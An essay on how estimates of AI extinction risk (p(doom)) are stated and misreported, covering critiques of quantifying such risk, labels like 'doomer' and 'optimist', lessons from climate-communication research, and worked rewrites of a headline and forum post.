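Philip Tetlock noticed early in his research that many experts made predictions too vague for anyone to prove wrong. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes his remedy, which is to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford says that waiting is not much use when the prediction is human extinction.

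Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which forecasts AI disasters of increasing size, from one that kills a thousand people to one that kills a tenth of humanity. People can observe the smaller disasters and may learn from them about the larger ones. The project's AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Without the date, a reader could misjudge either figure by a factor of ten.

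Leaving out the event a probability refers to can cause larger errors. A writer on LessWrong reports meeting people who think AI might kill 99.999 percent of humanity but keep a few thousand people alive to study, and who therefore put their p(doom) at about zero. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad.

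People who repeat an estimate can also get its time span or its source wrong, as some news reports did with Evan Hubinger's. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his "within the next decade" and a few lines later changes it to "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over a decade would be only about 4 percent by 2030. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, kept the ten years but attributed the figure to Jacob Coxon, so its readers can't use it to describe Hubinger's position.

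### Objections to giving a number

Some critics would drop the number as well as the label. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, argues that a percentage from the head of alignment science at Anthropic implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. Epidemiologists arguing about Covid-19 had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold was agreeing with Bryan Cantrill, another engineer, who had called it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear in this way. Gold thinks people should warn the public and explain how things could go wrong, but without inventing a probability.

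Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the most thorough objection to putting a probability on extinction by AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers can use the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which a good track record might support.

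Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster is accurate about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if both forecast events of every degree of likelihood, they would need to make around a hundred million forecasts for the first to be 95 percent sure of getting the better score under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

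This is a strong argument against treating 10 percent as a measurement of the danger, but a much weaker one against using it to describe what somebody thinks. A number can accurately report Hubinger's credence even if that credence is a poor guide to the future. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the use of these numbers in policy. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that quantitative forecasts are good in general, and that they mainly wanted policymakers to recognise that these ones don't come from a validated model. *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, accepts the numbers on the condition that everyone reads them as subjective confidence. A writer can meet that condition by writing "Hubinger puts the chance at over 10 percent" instead of "there is a 10 percent chance",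 which nobody knows to be true.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and doesn't require a series of past cases. But they say they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to their argument. They also say that restricting AI is unnecessary, and a commenter on the essay made the better objection that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

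Gold's alternative, a warning in words, can hide how large a risk the speaker has in mind. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that an AI safety researcher asked about AI risk and a climate scientist asked about climate change will both call the risk "high". The participant added that some of those safety researchers, though cheerful, turn out to believe that you and your children will probably die. In this participant's experience, asking for a p(doom) usually reveals this belief, even in people who first complain about the term.

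### Saying how good the evidence is

A percentage also doesn't show how much a person knows. According to Axios, 10 percent can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. From these, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, so your "belief" in a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, since you know two are blank, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents your ignorance about the three sides you haven't seen.

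Two people who both say 25 percent can hold very different views. One may think the evidence supports catastrophe to a degree of 0.25 and safety to a degree of 0.75, with nothing left unknown. The other may put these at 0.001 and 0.003, which is the same one-to-three ratio, and regard the remaining 0.996 as ignorance. The second person has almost no evidence that catastrophe is coming, but finds it almost entirely plausible because there is almost no evidence of safety either.

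These extra figures are as subjective as the first one, so they probably wouldn't satisfy Gold, and few readers would understand a set of three. A plain remark such as "She says 25 percent, but calls it mostly a guess" provides most of the benefit, because readers can see which of the two people she resembles.

### Whether p(doom) is a bad meme

The LessWrong writer who had met people with a p(doom) of about zero is part of the safety community and thinks extinction by AI is a serious danger, but objects to the term "p(doom)". "My p(doom) is 40 percent" sounds precise, so two people can misunderstand each other without noticing. The writer doesn't mind vague statements like "I'm worried about AI", because listeners know they have learned little from them.

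The same writer worries about double counting. Suppose two people guess how many beans are in a jar. The first writes down 1,000. The second would have said 5,000, but sees the first guess and writes 3,000 instead. Their private opinions average 3,000, but their written answers average 2,000, because the first guess counts in both answers. People who adjust their p(doom) towards those of respected colleagues distort any average of the community's views in the same way.

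The writer also calls p(doom) fatalistic, because a single figure leaves out what people can do. Someone may give a low figure because she expects humanity to see the danger and slow down. For example, she might think a slowdown is 80 percent likely, and put the risk at 2 percent with one and 50 percent without. Her p(doom) is then about 12 percent (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50), which a listener could easily take as a reason to continue at full speed. Giving the 2 percent and 50 percent figures separately would prevent that mistake.

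Several people defended the term. One said that you can easily remove the vagueness by defining the event when you answer, for instance as everyone dying within a generation after superintelligence arrives. Zvi Mowshowitz had told the writer in person that the phrase is at least catchy enough to make people think about a risk they would otherwise ignore. Liron Shapira, who asks the guests on his show for their p(doom), conceded that arguing over 30 or 70 percent would waste time. But he finds that over a third of his guests don't accept any figure between 10 and 90 percent, and that their policy views often follow from this. He hosted a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, and found their dispute much clearer once Tegmark had said over 90 percent and Ball under 0.1 percent.

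One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament recalled that arguing about a well-defined version of p(doom) was frustrating, but showed that the main disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world this century at all. The precise question did not settle anything, but by this account it revealed that people who seemed to disagree about danger were largely disagreeing about how powerful AI would become, which neither a label nor a loosely defined percentage would have shown.

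### Replacement words

People who dislike both the labels and the numbers have looked for better words. Four have had some use, and each has a drawback.

A forum commenter who found the term *AI risk skeptic* in a research paper recommended it because it seemed clear. It specifies what the person doubts, which distinguishes a risk skeptic from someone who thinks AI will never achieve much. But the "skeptics" in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project still differed enormously from one another.

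The institute called the other side in that project "concerned." The term is polite, and people described this way rarely object. But it implies that everyone else is unconcerned, which is why one of the skeptics resented it.

Gowers (2026) uses the word *worried* in his title, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, and the LessWrong writer suggests asking people how worried they are instead of asking for a p(doom). The word suits people who can't give a number. Gowers, a mathematician, was less worried than the founder of a new AI safety institute, but he joined its advisory panel because he did not know how worried he ought to be. But worry is a feeling that depends on temperament and on what else a person has to worry about. Until recently, Gowers was mostly anxious about climate change.

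Nevin Freeman looked for an alternative to "doomer" and chose *AI prepper*. Its advantage is that a prepper does something about the danger, so the word can't mean a fatalist. But it also suggests a person stocking a bunker, which wouldn't protect anyone from extinction. The commenter who liked "AI risk skeptic" had a low opinion of the term.

None of these has replaced the old words, probably for reasons more social than linguistic. People who use "doomer" as an insult don't want a fairer term, and everyone else already knows roughly what it means. Some people see no problem with the old words. Another commenter in the same discussion insisted that "it's not that deep": optimists think AI will go well, and pessimists think it will go badly.

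### What climate researchers found about labels

The climate debate has had a similar problem with labels such as "alarmist", "skeptic" and "denier". In a 2015 review of research on these labels, Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman concluded that the labels tend to set up two opposing sides and hide the differences among people who share one, and that paying attention to people's reasons would be more constructive than sorting them. Many of those called deniers heard an allusion to Holocaust denial, and many scientists objected to "skeptic" because they regard scepticism as part of their job.

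In the same year, the Associated Press, whose style guide many newspapers follow, told its journalists to replace both words with "climate change doubters" or "those who reject mainstream climate science". The longer phrase is clumsy, but it describes what these people believe.

Another approach is to have more groups. Edward Maibach, Connie Roser-Renouf and Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed 2,164 American adults in 2008 and looked for clusters in their answers to 36 questions about beliefs, involvement, behaviour and preferred policies. The result was the "Six Americas":

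| Group | Share in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Alarmed | 18% |
| Concerned | 33% |
| Cautious | 19% |
| Disengaged | 12% |
| Doubtful | 11% |
| Dismissive | 7% |

Dividing people into believers and deniers would have forced the Cautious and the Disengaged, almost a third of the population, into camps where they did not belong. The scheme also uses both beliefs and policy views, so it does not depend on one following from the other.

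Sorting people into six groups by their views on AI, as researchers have done for climate change, would help pollsters more than journalists. Nobody can place a public figure in one of the groups without a questionnaire, though the climate researchers later found that four questions sorted people fairly well. Labels such as "Alarmed" and "Dismissive" are also not neutral. And the statistical method divides people into groups even when their views vary smoothly, so its results don't prove that distinct camps exist.

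### Keeping the word and naming the comparison group

A writer who wants to keep "optimist" can say "optimistic by the standards of AI safety researchers". This removes the most common misunderstanding. It also works for people who have never given a number, as long as the writer has other evidence of their views.

The phrase doesn't help readers who don't know what those standards are. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts, and that her figure was about a thousand times higher than they would accept from a techno-optimist, which implies a cut-off of roughly 0.015 percent. If Khan had called herself an optimist "compared with the people who build these systems", listeners would have known what kind of claim she was making, though not whether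 it was true.

An exact statement also names the comparison group. Gowers remarks that a 30 percent chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position "in some circles". That is correct, and it implies that other circles may differ, but readers can't tell which circles these are or how large they are. A more exact description names the group and gives its median and the date of the survey, as in "optimistic by the standards of AI safety leaders, whose median was 25 percent in February 2026".

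### Putting a word beside a number

Many readers find a word easier to take in than a percentage, so a writer may want to use both. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a fixed vocabulary for this. A table in its 2007 report defined "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent, "likely" as above 66 percent, "unlikely" as below 33 percent and "very unlikely" as below 10 percent.

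In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understood these terms as intended. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, others could also consult the table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the term in each sentence.

Readers who saw only words gave answers much closer to 50 percent than the IPCC had intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. Giving readers the table hardly helped. Putting numbers in the sentence did help, though many answers still fell outside the official ranges. Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and reported in 2014 that the pattern was much the same everywhere.

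These experiments tested probability words, and nobody has shown that the results apply to labels for people. If anything, they should apply more strongly to labels, because "optimist" has no official range for readers to look up. It therefore helps to put the number in the same sentence as the word, since a definition in a footnote or glossary will do little good.

Choosing a word for a probability is hard because the word can also draw attention to one outcome over another. By the IPCC's definitions a 10 percent risk is "unlikely", but a newspaper that called human extinction "unlikely (10 percent)" would seem to be reassuring its readers. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found in 1999 that people were much readier to recommend a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose success was "quite uncertain", although they took both phrases to mean about the same probability.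 "Optimist" and "doomer" presumably have a similar effect, and two writers could apply them to the same 10 percent estimate while both reporting the number correctly.

### Rewriting a headline

Headline writers like "doomer" because it is short. Lichtenberg's headline used it for a whole period, the "AI doomer moment" of September 2026. Suppose a newspaper runs an interview with Elena Novak, an invented AI researcher, under the headline "AI doomer demands crackdown on tech giants".

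1. *Credence.* In the interview, Novak says 10 percent. One writer on the subject recalls that at some point a p(doom) over 10 percent came to count as a doomer's, so the newspaper may have had that cut-off in mind. Its readers are more likely to imagine someone who expects the end of the world. "10 percent" replaces "doomer".
2. *Event.* She was talking about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The newspaper can't shorten this to "extinction". If she gives extinction 3 percent and disempowerment 7, the shorter version would more than triple her estimate.
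3. *Time span.* She said "by 2100".
4. *Comparison group.* A newspaper's readers need a group whose members did not join it because they were afraid of AI. The median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey also gave 10 percent, to a similar event with no end date. Novak's figure stops at 2100, so she may be slightly more worried than the median researcher, but "about the median" is fair.
5. *Policy.* The "crackdown" turns out to be a legal requirement for independent tests before companies release their most powerful systems. She opposes a general pause.

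The result is a sentence for the top of the article:

> Elena Novak, an AI researcher, thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, which is about the median estimate among AI researchers. She wants governments to require independent tests before companies release their most powerful systems.

That is too long for a headline, but "Researcher sees 10% risk of AI catastrophe by 2100, wants independent tests" would fit. This leaves out the comparison group and the exact event, which can go in the article's first sentence.

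### Rewriting a forum post

Someone on an AI safety forum might write about the same interview, "Novak is one of the optimists, so I don't expect her to support regulation." Her credence, the event and the time span are the same as before, so only the other two parts need to be worked out.

The writer evidently means that Novak is an optimist among safety specialists. The median estimate among safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 was 25 percent and the lower quartile was 14, but these estimates covered catastrophe from any cause, not only AI. If Novak gives other causes 3 percent, her total is at most 13, which is still in the leaders' lowest quarter. If she gives them 8, her total could be as high as 18, which is above the lowest quarter but still below the median, so "optimistic" is accurate in either case.

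The second half of the post does not survive. The writer inferred Novak's policy view from her label, and the interview contradicts the inference. The corrected post reads:

> Novak estimates a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That is optimistic by the standards of AI safety leaders, whose median estimate is 25 percent, but she wants mandatory independent tests of the most powerful systems.

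A reader who saw only the original headline and post would have thought one of them was badly wrong about Novak. The rewritten sentences can both be true, and differ mainly in whom they compare her with.

Real statements are seldom this complete. Hubinger's post, which Newport quotes, gives a credence, an event and a time span but doesn't name a policy. Fortune (2026) similarly complained that Coxon had not suggested any new legislation. A careful writer would leave the policy blank or ask about it, rather than assume the one that people with such estimates are supposed to want.

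### When a short label is good enough

A label is enough when readers already know the position behind it, and it saves repeating a long description every time a person's name comes up. An article that has already given Novak's position in full can refer to "the more optimistic Novak" a few paragraphs later. Colleagues who know one another's estimates can call each other doomers without confusion. Labels also work for people at the far ends of the range. Someone inviting speakers to a debate could describe Tegmark as a pessimist and Ball as an optimist, because almost any cut-off and any comparison group would sort them the same way.

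How much detail a reader needs depends on what the reader has to decide. A doctoral researcher whom Marcus quotes on estimating AI risk recommends starting with the decision, since p(doom) matters only when it affects specific choices. If a foundation funds anyone who thinks the risk is above 1 percent, it doesn't need to know whether an applicant says 10 or 60 percent. A legislator choosing between mandatory tests and a pause would learn little from either figure, and should ask Novak which policy she wants.
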